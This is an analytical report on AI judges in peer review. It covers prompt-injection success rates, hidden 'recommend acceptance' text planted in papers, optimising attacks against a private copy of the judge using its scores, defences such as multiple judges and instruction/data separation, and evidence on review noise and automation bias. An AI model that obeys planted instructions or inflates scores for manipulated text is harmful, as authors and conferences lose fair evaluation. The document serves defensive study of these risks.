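| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Coding agents, adaptive attack | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |

The two companies use different tests, so only figures in the same row of the table are comparable. The Claude figures date from June, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented a newer version in November.

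The Gray Swan result is the most useful check on OpenAI's own numbers because the attacks came from outside the company. GPT-6 Astra's training continued the GPT-Red approach, so the model should do especially well against GPT-Red. It also improved against the outside attacks, but an attacker with 15 attempts still had about a one-in-twelve chance of succeeding.

### What tests on agents show about scores

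In all these tests, the attacker wants the model to take an action, such as sending a file, changing a price or deleting data, and the tester can check whether it did. An author who manipulates a model reviewer wants a higher score, so the evidence applies only partly to peer review.

An author can make only indirect attacks, and TechRepublic lists uploaded files among the routes for these. The closest figure for authors' hidden instructions with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore 3.77%, about 75 times the better-known 0.05%.

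A model trained to ignore commands in emails and web pages should also be better at ignoring "recommend acceptance" in a paper, and there is some evidence that it is. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.4 received an early form of this training. In the *SafeReview* test, the planted passages raised GPT-5.4's ratings by 0.61 points and the two Gemini models' ratings by more than 2 points. Other differences between the companies' models could also explain the gap.

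But 0.61 points is enough to change many decisions, and a test of actions, such as whether an agent cancels an order, would not detect it. A model acting as a judge can ignore an explicit command and still score the paper slightly higher, which benefits the author.

The training method also requires knowing what the right behaviour is. In GPT-Red's scenarios, the defender should finish the task it started with. For reviewing, *SafeReview* treats the review of the clean paper as correct, which makes sense because the planted sentences add no science. A developer could give GPT-Red the goal of raising a score and train against it in the same way. But the clean review is no longer a safe reference when the attacker rewrites the paper's own explanations, since a clearer explanation may deserve a better score and an inflated one doesn't. Somebody would have to decide which changes should count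 before training could begin.

### How the odds build up over repeated tries

An attack with success rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k independent tries, so a low success rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The table applies this formula to GPT-6 Astra's indirect rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's direct rate, and a rate of 3%, which is close to the indirect rates for the GPT-5.6 models.

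| Success rate per try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | almost 100% | 23 |
| 0.21% | 4% | 88% | 330 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 39% | 1,386 |

An author working by hand might try 20 versions of a paper, while one using a program could try 1,000. At the $0.25 that Baumann and colleagues paid for each rewritten paper, that would cost $250. Automation therefore removes much of the benefit of a low success rate per attempt.

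In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent, and this usually helps the defender. If an attack always works on 3 papers in 100 and never works on the other 97, its average success rate stays at 3% however often each author tries. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 lie between this case and full independence. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after eight. With extra safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

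Feedback helps the attacker. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure, but GPT-Red observes each response and adjusts its next attempt, so its chance of success can rise over successive attempts. An LLM judge gives especially useful feedback because it returns a score, whereas an agent that refuses to send a file shows no partial success. If a planted passage moves a rating from 5.0 to 5.2, the author knows which version to develop further, even though the paper hasn't been accepted.

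An author makes these attempts on a private copy of the judge, so the probability of getting a paper through is the probability of finding a version that succeeds on the copy multiplied by the probability that this version also succeeds in the real review. Organisers can reduce the second probability but can do little about the first.

### Several different judges

Using several judges can reduce the risk of a successful attack. If an attack has a 20% chance of fooling each of three judges, and their failures are independent, it fools at least two of them 10.4% of the time and all three 0.8% of the time. If the judges share the same weakness and always fail together, both figures are 20%.

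Running one model several times provides little protection. *SafeReview*'s system collects four reviews of each paper from the same model. In 140 papers where the defence later worked, the attack cut the standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 to 0.09, and all four were usually 6, the lowest rating that crossed the acceptance threshold. Organisers could treat such close agreement as a warning sign, but a person reading the reviews might not notice the attack because the wording varied as much as before. An attacker who knew about this check could also ask for a range of good scores.

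Models from different companies should have less in common, but the *SafeReview* attack worked on models from two companies without having been trained against either. The models' average ratings give a rough idea of how a mixed panel would have performed. The median of the averages for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 rose from 5.28 before the attack to 7.41 after it, because both Gemini models were less resistant than GPT-5.4. Taking the lowest of the three averages would have limited the rise to 0.93 points, from 5.24 to 6.17. But if a panel always used the lowest rating, one mistaken judge could get a good paper rejected.

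Disagreement among judges may be more useful than a vote. If one judge rates a paper much higher than the other judges do, a person can look for the reason. This only works if the judges normally agree fairly well, and it can't detect an attack that works on all of them.

### Separating instructions from data by design

The defences described so far try to make the model behave better. Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes follow instructions it should ignore, and to limit the consequences. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider can trick it into using powers that the outsider lacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends thinking about prompt injection this way, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

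An agent that handles email could use two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the date of the meeting in this message and add it to the calendar". The second reads the message and can return only a date. Ordinary software carries out the plan. An instruction in the message to forward private files has no effect, because the model that reads it can't add steps to the plan. The attacker can still supply a false date. Similarly, a fixed rule against selling below cost would have blocked the vending machine's $0.50 prices regardless of the agent's output.

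Strict separation makes agents less useful. The Record reports that the person who proposed one design acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

As with the false date, software can ensure that an LLM judge returns only a whole number from 1 to 6, but not that the score is right. The experimental method of Zverev and colleagues, which marks data inside the model, makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the submitted paper, but it can't determine how far the model should believe the paper's text.

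Separation still protects much of the process around the score. If the model reads each paper in a fresh session, text in one paper can't lower a rival's score. If the model has no access to reviewers' names or other submissions, it can't leak them. Ordinary code, rather than the model, can combine the scores and apply the threshold.

Organisers could divide the review into narrow questions and give the model only the passages needed for each. The model would then not receive an instruction hidden in the appendix when answering a question about sample size. To influence every answer, an author would have to plant text throughout the paper, which would be easier to find. This method suits checks such as whether the paper reports its sample size or shares its data. It is much less suited to judging originality or importance, which requires considering the whole paper.

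### The case that LLM judges cannot be secured

None of these defences stops every attack, and some people conclude that LLMs should never perform high-integrity evaluation. Their argument has three premises:

1. High-integrity evaluation needs a guarantee that interested parties can't steer the verdict.
2. An LLM enforces no boundary between orders and data, so nobody can give such a guarantee.
3. Attackers adapt, so a defence that works today will fail once they have studied it.

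Human reviewing has never met the standard set by the first premise. Referees have friends and rivals, some collude, and hundreds at ICML 2026 broke a rule they had explicitly accepted. Conferences manage this risk by using several reviewers and investigating complaints. If they can accept a small risk of corruption from people, they need a reason to require that software carry no such risk.

An LLM judge should have to meet a stricter limit on its failure rate than a single referee does, though even a strict limit doesn't guarantee security. One good reason is that a phrase that works on an LLM judge may work on every paper it reads, while an author who wins over a referee affects only the few papers that person reviews.

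The second premise is correct about how current models work. In December 2025, the NCSC's David C wrote that there was "a good chance" that prompt injection would never be properly mitigated the way SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases, has been. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card similarly describes jailbreaks, related attacks in which users try to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, as "an endemic issue for AI models".

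But the lack of a guarantee doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. The NCSC treats prompt injection as a residual risk to manage through careful design and operation, not as a reason for organisations to give up on LLMs. Managing that risk may mean restricting what a system is used for.

A low attack success rate may be enough for some purposes. Suppose that at a conference the size of ICML 2026, 1% of the papers (247) contain a hidden instruction that the author never tested. If 3% of these instructions succeed, about seven papers get an undeserved score. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the expected number falls to about one paper every two years, far fewer than the number of decisions distorted by human error.

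The risk looks much higher if the same 247 authors test their attacks privately first. If each made 1,000 independent tries with a 0.21% chance of success per try, about 217 of them would find a version that worked in private. Some of those versions might not work in the real review. Low odds are therefore reassuring about careless authors, but organisers worried about determined ones need to measure how well attacks transfer to their own system.

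The third premise is well supported, since researchers who design attacks around a particular published defence have usually defeated it. But defenders adapt too, and measured attack success has fallen sharply. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18, and success within 15 attempts on the outside test fell by more than two thirds. The trend could slow, and OpenAI says it kept finding new attacks that broke existing models as it scaled up GPT-Red's training. Still, evidence from 2025 that hidden text can manipulate every model is a poor guide to the models a conference could use now.

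Peer review also gives the defender an advantage that most AI agents lack. Authors must submit their final file by the deadline, and the organisers can choose or update the judge model afterwards. An attacker may spend weeks tuning a paper to one model, only for a different one to be used to review it. Some of the attack will carry over, as it did from DeepReviewer to GPT-5.4, but the attacker cannot adjust it after the deadline.

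The argument therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that hidden instructions will remain a serious threat to a well-run LLM judge. Paper laundering is harder to defend against, and it doesn't depend on the second premise. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to read the author's claims and decide how much to believe them. Newer judges may be somewhat harder to impress. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, repeated rewriting gained about a third less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Resistance to injected commands has improved much faster, and the system-card tests, which count forbidden actions, don't measure resistance to laundering.

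## What language models add to reviewing, compared with human reviewers alone

Even a well-defended LLM judge carries some risk of manipulation, so organisers need to know what they would gain from using one. An LLM could catch errors that people miss, give authors better feedback, save reviewers' time and bring decisions forward. Researchers have measured the first two benefits, with varying success, but the other two are still mostly assumed. All four are relative to human reviewing, which is noisier than many authors realise.

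### How much human reviewers disagree

In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) points out that the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before the reviewers discussed the papers and 0.586 afterwards. Discussion within each committee therefore barely increased agreement between the two.

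Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so researchers usually study what reviewers have in common. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) defines the target as the average assessment that all eligible reviewers would give. A conference estimates that average from three or four reviewers, so a paper's score depends partly on which reviewers it gets.

First impressions of ICLR papers have become less informative since then. Arbuzov and colleagues used the public first-round ratings to estimate how well two reviews of the same paper agree. The correlation fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. These figures describe single reviews, whereas the NeurIPS figures describe averages, which are steadier. If two single reviews have correlation ρ, two separate averages of k reviews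 have correlation

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.19 and three reviews per paper, this gives 0.41. Two committees at ICLR 2027 would therefore probably have agreed less than the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, though the conferences differ in other ways.

Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference with the noise, rating scale and number of reviews of ICLR 2027, accepting the top 32% of papers by average score. In the simulation, 41% of the accepted papers did not belong in the top 32%, and the conference rejected a quarter of the papers in the top tenth. A second run with new reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers accepted in the first run, while a random draw would be expected to accept 32% of them.

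Careless reviewers don't seem to be the main cause of the loss of accuracy. Between 2023 and 2025, ratings of the same paper varied slightly less, but papers became harder to tell apart. The share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. In 2027 ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, which together account for most of that year's loss of accuracy in the simulation.

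*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no significant trend in ICLR's review noise from 2017 to 2025. The two results may be compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in the final ratings either. Reviewers often change their ratings after reading the authors' response and each other's reviews. On papers that reached a decision in 2025, they raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%, and the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes without giving the reviewers any new information, agreement also rose but the choice of papers got worse. Real responses contain new information, so actual discussion may help more than the simulation suggests.

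Hiring enough reviewers to give each ICLR 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would be expensive. It would take about 33,000 more reviews, or about 50 years of full-time work, assuming three hours per review. In the simulation, adding these reviews raised the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

### What extra LLM opinions are worth

An LLM review costs far less than three hours of an expert's time, so a conference could in principle reduce the noise by collecting many LLM reviews of each paper. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this with panels of up to eight LLMs from different model families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because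 their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

A standard formula shows why adding judges soon stops helping. If n judges are equally noisy and any two of them have errors with correlation c, the panel is worth as much as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If each LLM is as accurate as one person and people's errors are independent, a panel of eight LLMs worth 2.4 to 3.0 people implies that the correlation c between the LLMs' errors is between 0.24 and 0.33. As the panel grows, the number of people it is worth approaches 1/c, so even an unlimited number of such LLMs would be worth only three or four people. This estimate is rough because human errors are somewhat correlated.

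Mueller also followed the panels through rebuttal, discussion and a final decision, and the shared errors persisted. None of six remedies, including more varied models and discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgement and improved the scores. Mueller advises against letting LLM panels score papers without a human involved.

The equivalent of two or three extra reviewers would still be valuable to a conference that gives each paper only three reviews. But Mueller's papers date from 2021 to 2025, and a model may remember what happened to an older paper. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, or whose authors had withdrawn them. The model named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. An older version, Claude Opus 4.6, said it recognised 11 papers that had been accepted or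 rejected, and it accepted all 11. Based on its record on other papers, it would have been expected to accept about five.

Guo avoided this problem by testing 20 models on ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. Three models' rankings agreed with two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human reviewer did, but the margins were too uncertain to be conclusive. ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has preregistered the method for scoring the models' predictions against them.

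### Does an LLM judge repeat its own score?

An author's result would depend less on luck if the judge always gave the same paper the same score. A team at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score on all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

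Voss argues that a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model gives its usual score with probability q on each run, independently, it will do so ten times in a row with probability q¹⁰. Setting q¹⁰ to the headline figure of 0.565 gives q = 0.94. Papers surely differ in how hard they are to score, but GPT-6 Sol must have been much steadier from one run to the next than one would guess from that figure.

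Human reviewers agree with each other less often than repeated runs of GPT-6 Sol do. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of reviewers who had rated the same ICLR paper. Only 33.9% of the pairs gave the same score, and about a fifth were at least four points apart. GPT-6 Sol gave the same score in all ten runs on 56.5% of papers, so any two of its runs matched on at least that share.

This comparison is not entirely fair to the human reviewers, who had different expertise, and some of their disagreement was useful to the area chair. A fairer test would have one referee score the same paper twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first score. Authors, however, are affected both by differences between referees and by each referee's own inconsistency. If a conference used one fixed model, authors would no longer depend on the luck of which referee they get, but they would also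 lose the benefit of hearing from several different experts.

A judge can also be consistent because it gives almost every submission the same verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra passed no submissions in the later stages of the assessment, so its perfect agreement there means little.

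### When a new version changes the verdict

Replacing a model with a newer version can change scores far more than running the same version again. Guo gave two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, the same 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of them weak or clear accepts, while Opus 5.5 rated 10% that way. Two Google models showed a similar gap on 60 papers.

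| Judge | Papers or reviews | Rated as acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, all first-round ICLR 2027 reviews | 125,031 reviews | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 183 papers | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 183 papers | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 papers | 68% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | 15% |

In both comparisons, the newer model accepted no paper that the older one had rejected. Random variation can't explain the gap, since repeating the test with either Opus version on a smaller set of papers moved only one paper across the threshold. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help either, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

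Part of the difference comes from the criticism itself. Guo removed the scores from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and asked each model to rate the papers from the criticism alone. Averaged over the two raters, the Opus 5.5 reviews led to acceptance 35 percentage points less often than the Opus 4.6 reviews. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find many more real faults, which count against papers that a human reviewer might have accepted despite them.

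The models' rankings are more consistent than their verdicts. When asked where each paper stood among all submissions, the two Opus versions gave answers that correlated at 0.73 across 57 papers. If each had accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest, they would have agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, whereas their actual ratings agreed on only 32. An organiser who wants consistent results should therefore use an LLM to rank papers and retest any cut-off whenever the model changes.

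Models released around the same time can disagree just as widely. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four of six AI reviewers rated 80% to 99% of 150 papers a weak accept or better, while the other two, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, did so for 7% and 17%. Older models were often generous. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of 137 papers from a conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. In Guo's tests, by contrast, none of the newer OpenAI models accepted more than 29%.

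### Errors caught

Human reviewers miss many errors. Kim and colleagues note that in one experiment at a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. According to slides published by NeurIPS, GPT-4, a model from 2023, consistently identified one error of this kind and sometimes found another when researchers steered it.

Researchers have run larger tests on newer systems. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant one error in each of 783 copies of papers that AAAI had accepted in 2025. They reviewed the copies with the system that AAAI used for its 2026 conference, and also with a single request to the model. A second model judged whether each review identified the planted error.

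| Where the error was planted | Number | Found with a single request | Found by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the system's design matters. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot will probably get results closer to the first of the two. The system also lost some errors when it combined the stages into one review. The stage that assessed significance found 53% of the errors of that kind, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

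No human reviewers took this test, so it can't show that the system finds more errors than they would. Errors written by an LLM may also be easier for another LLM to notice than the mistakes researchers make. Still, a system that finds almost two thirds of planted errors would be a useful addition to reviewers who may find very few.

False alarms are harder to measure than caught errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in real papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then used panels of three LLMs to assess the reviews. The panel members' judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on whether a review had found a known error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified. A review that lists 27 weaknesses has more chances to include the planted error than one that lists 12, so a catch rate means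 little without a reliable count of false alarms.

LLM judges also miss things that people see. Mueller's panels of eight missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey at AAAI, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The errors a conference catches will also depend on which model it uses. In Guo's tests, Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, while Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 reported none.

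These results support adding an LLM review to the human ones much more strongly than they support replacing a human reviewer.

### Better feedback

The largest test of LLM reviews at a real conference so far was AAAI's 2026 round. An LLM reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than a dollar each. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. OpenAI, whose model wrote the AI reviews, donated the computing credits.

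Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members about individual reviews and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table gives the differences the team reports for eight of the nine, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews.

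| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
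| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly. Of the reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said it had not. The reviews seem to have been more useful for improving papers than for deciding which to accept.

The survey was voluntary, and few people took part. Authors gave 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors were more favourable than committee members. Overall, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, but Baumann and colleagues cite another survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

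A randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 tested a more modest form of help, in which an LLM commented on the reviewer's draft review and left the judgement of the paper to the reviewer. The effect was limited, since only 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, according to Kim and colleagues' summary. The revised reviews were longer, and people who compared them without knowing which were which found them more informative. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the AAAI survey.

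Outside computer science, the evidence is mixed but has recently become more favourable. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the two researchers could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which came from an LLM and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

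Most of these studies measure whether people like a review, which depends only partly on whether it is right. In another NeurIPS experiment, researchers padded reviews with useless material, such as a copy of the paper's abstract, and asked people to rate the results. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. An LLM can easily produce a long review, so organisers should be wary of any quality rating that doesn't account for length. However, respondents at AAAI complained that the AI reviews were too long, so readers may not always reward length.

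### What the ICML 2026 trial tested

For 2026, ICML had one reviewing policy that banned LLMs completely and another that allowed limited help with understanding papers and polishing reviews. Kim and colleagues compared the two in a randomised trial. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, switched a random 10% to the ban, and left the rest under the limited-use policy.

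| Average result | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were statistically significant. Reviews under the limited-use policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated their quality 0.08 points higher. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in quality fell to 0.04 points.

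The team also randomised reviewers, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. At least one reviewer from each group reviewed 940 of the papers, so the team could compare reviews of the same paper. Reviews from the limited-use group were 5.5% longer, but scores and quality ratings were almost identical across the two groups. The gain in quality therefore appeared in only one of the two comparisons, and longer reviews may explain part of it.

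The trial compared two policies that both forbade using LLMs to judge papers. Reviewers who followed either policy formed their opinions without a model's help, so we would expect similar scores if most reviewers complied. These results are therefore not good evidence that LLMs neither help nor harm reviewing.

Many did not obey, which makes the effect of LLM use even harder to estimate. A detection program classed 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the randomised reviewers as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use. The policies thus changed the share of reviews containing AI-written text by only about 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy affected scores only through AI-written text, dividing this interval by 0.128 gives the possible effect of such text on one review:

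−0.067 / 0.128 ≈ −0.52 and 0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55

Writing a review with AI could therefore have raised or lowered its score by about half a point on a six-point scale without the trial detecting it. The range is much narrower for LLM use of any kind. In the survey after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under limited use and 22.5% under the ban said they had used an LLM, a gap of 69 percentage points. Dividing by 0.69 gives a range of about a tenth of a point either way, if the survey answers are typical of the randomised reviewers.

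Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a conference with room for about a quarter of its submissions will accept about a quarter under any policy. The rate could have stayed the same even if LLM help had led reviewers to choose better or worse papers. The trial does give organisers some reassurance that allowing limited help will not noticeably inflate scores, but it provides no evidence about an LLM judge that scores papers itself.

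### Hours saved and faster decisions

Nobody has yet shown that LLMs reduce the total hours a conference spends on reviewing. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers who used LLMs often reported saving time, but the trial did not time anyone. AAAI's pilot could not have saved reviewing hours directly, because the AI reviews did not replace any human reviews.

The pilot may even have added work, since AI reviews take time to read even when the organisers pay almost nothing for them. If two reviewers and two senior committee members spent ten minutes each on each AI review, the total would have been about 15,300 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Some respondents complained that the long reviews gave them extra work.

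Replacing human reviewers would save far more time. At three hours per review, dropping one human review from each of the 40,458 papers at ICLR 2027 would have saved about 121,000 hours, or 61 working years. This is an upper limit, because someone would have to check the LLM reviews. It also assumes that an LLM review is worth as much as the human review it replaces, and the shared errors in Mueller's panels suggest that this would become less true as more reviews were replaced.

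Arbuzov and colleagues propose saving time by redesigning the review process. An automated check would first remove papers with basic faults. Authors would then rank short summaries of one another's papers, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. The team estimates that this would take 87 working years for the 2027 submissions, compared with 188 for the first round of reviews that ICLR ran. No conference has tested the estimate. Most of the saving would come from writing fewer full reviews, and fairly little from software.

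Faster decisions are also an assumption so far. AAAI's system wrote its reviews in a day, but the conference's review process still ran from August to November. At ICML 2026, decisions came 92 days after the submission deadline, and reviewers had four weeks of that to write their reviews. Even if the reviews had been written instantly, assigning papers, hearing from authors, discussing the reviews and deciding would still have taken about 64 days. Journals might gain more, because editors can spend weeks looking for a willing referee. King and Worthington discuss faster publication as a possible benefit of AI reviews, but their experiments compared review quality and did not measure how quickly a journal reached decisions.

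## Human oversight and the enforcement of rules on AI use

Organisers who allow LLMs in peer review usually say that a person remains responsible for the result. AAAI left its decisions to people, and ICML made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. If people correct the model's mistakes, reliance on the model is low, and a manipulated AI review will rarely change the decision.

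Human oversight works only if the reviewer reads the paper and forms a view without the model's help, notices when the model's output is skewed, and has the time and a reason to overrule it. The check fails if any of these is missing, so the probabilities multiply. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer reads the paper properly 80% of the time, then notices half of the manipulated AI reviews, and overrules 80% of those. The reviewer would stop only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% of the manipulated reviews. A fairly conscientious person can therefore still be a weak safeguard.

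Noticing that an AI review has been manipulated is probably the hardest part of oversight. A review that gives a 7 instead of a 5 looks normal, because human reviewers often differ by that much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers who study automation distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Hidden text can cause both. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, it raised scores and removed criticisms of planted flaws. A human reviewer can check the criticisms an AI review contains, but has to find a flaw independently to notice that the review left it out.

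Area chairs are supposed to catch what reviewers miss, but many use LLMs too. Of the 160 area chairs who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026, 46.9% had used an LLM for their duties, and ICML had given them no specific guidance. Of the 72 who described how they used it, 45.8% had the LLM synthesize the reviewers' views. An area chair who relies on such a synthesis will have trouble noticing that a manipulated chatbot wrote one of the reviews.

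### How often people follow wrong advice

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases with optional suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% consulted. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the average scores as 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 23 points lower on those.

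The use of GPT-4o, an old model, hardly matters because the researchers chose the errors. A more serious limitation is that both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones. It doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised study, in which systematically biased AI recommendations did make clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

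Honest advice from an AI often helps. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, as they should have if they had reliably caught its mistakes while accepting its good advice.

People outside medicine also defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they had chosen candidates from different groups at equal rates.

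Reviewers may be more independent than this, since they are specialists and many distrust LLMs. At AAAI, only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members told Biswas and colleagues that an AI review had changed their evaluation. But people may not know what influenced them, and AAAI's system was not known to be under attack. Gal (2026) warns in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that inflated AI reviews could move editors from rejection towards acceptance.

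### Making the human check stronger

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. A conference could require reviewers to submit a score and a draft review before it shows them the AI review. But each reviewer would still do all the work, so the organisers would gain extra criticism without saving any time.

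The same research found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an equation has lost a minus sign, but confirming that a paper deserves a 7 for significance takes about as much work as judging its significance from scratch. Human checking should therefore work much better for specific, checkable criticisms than for overall scores.

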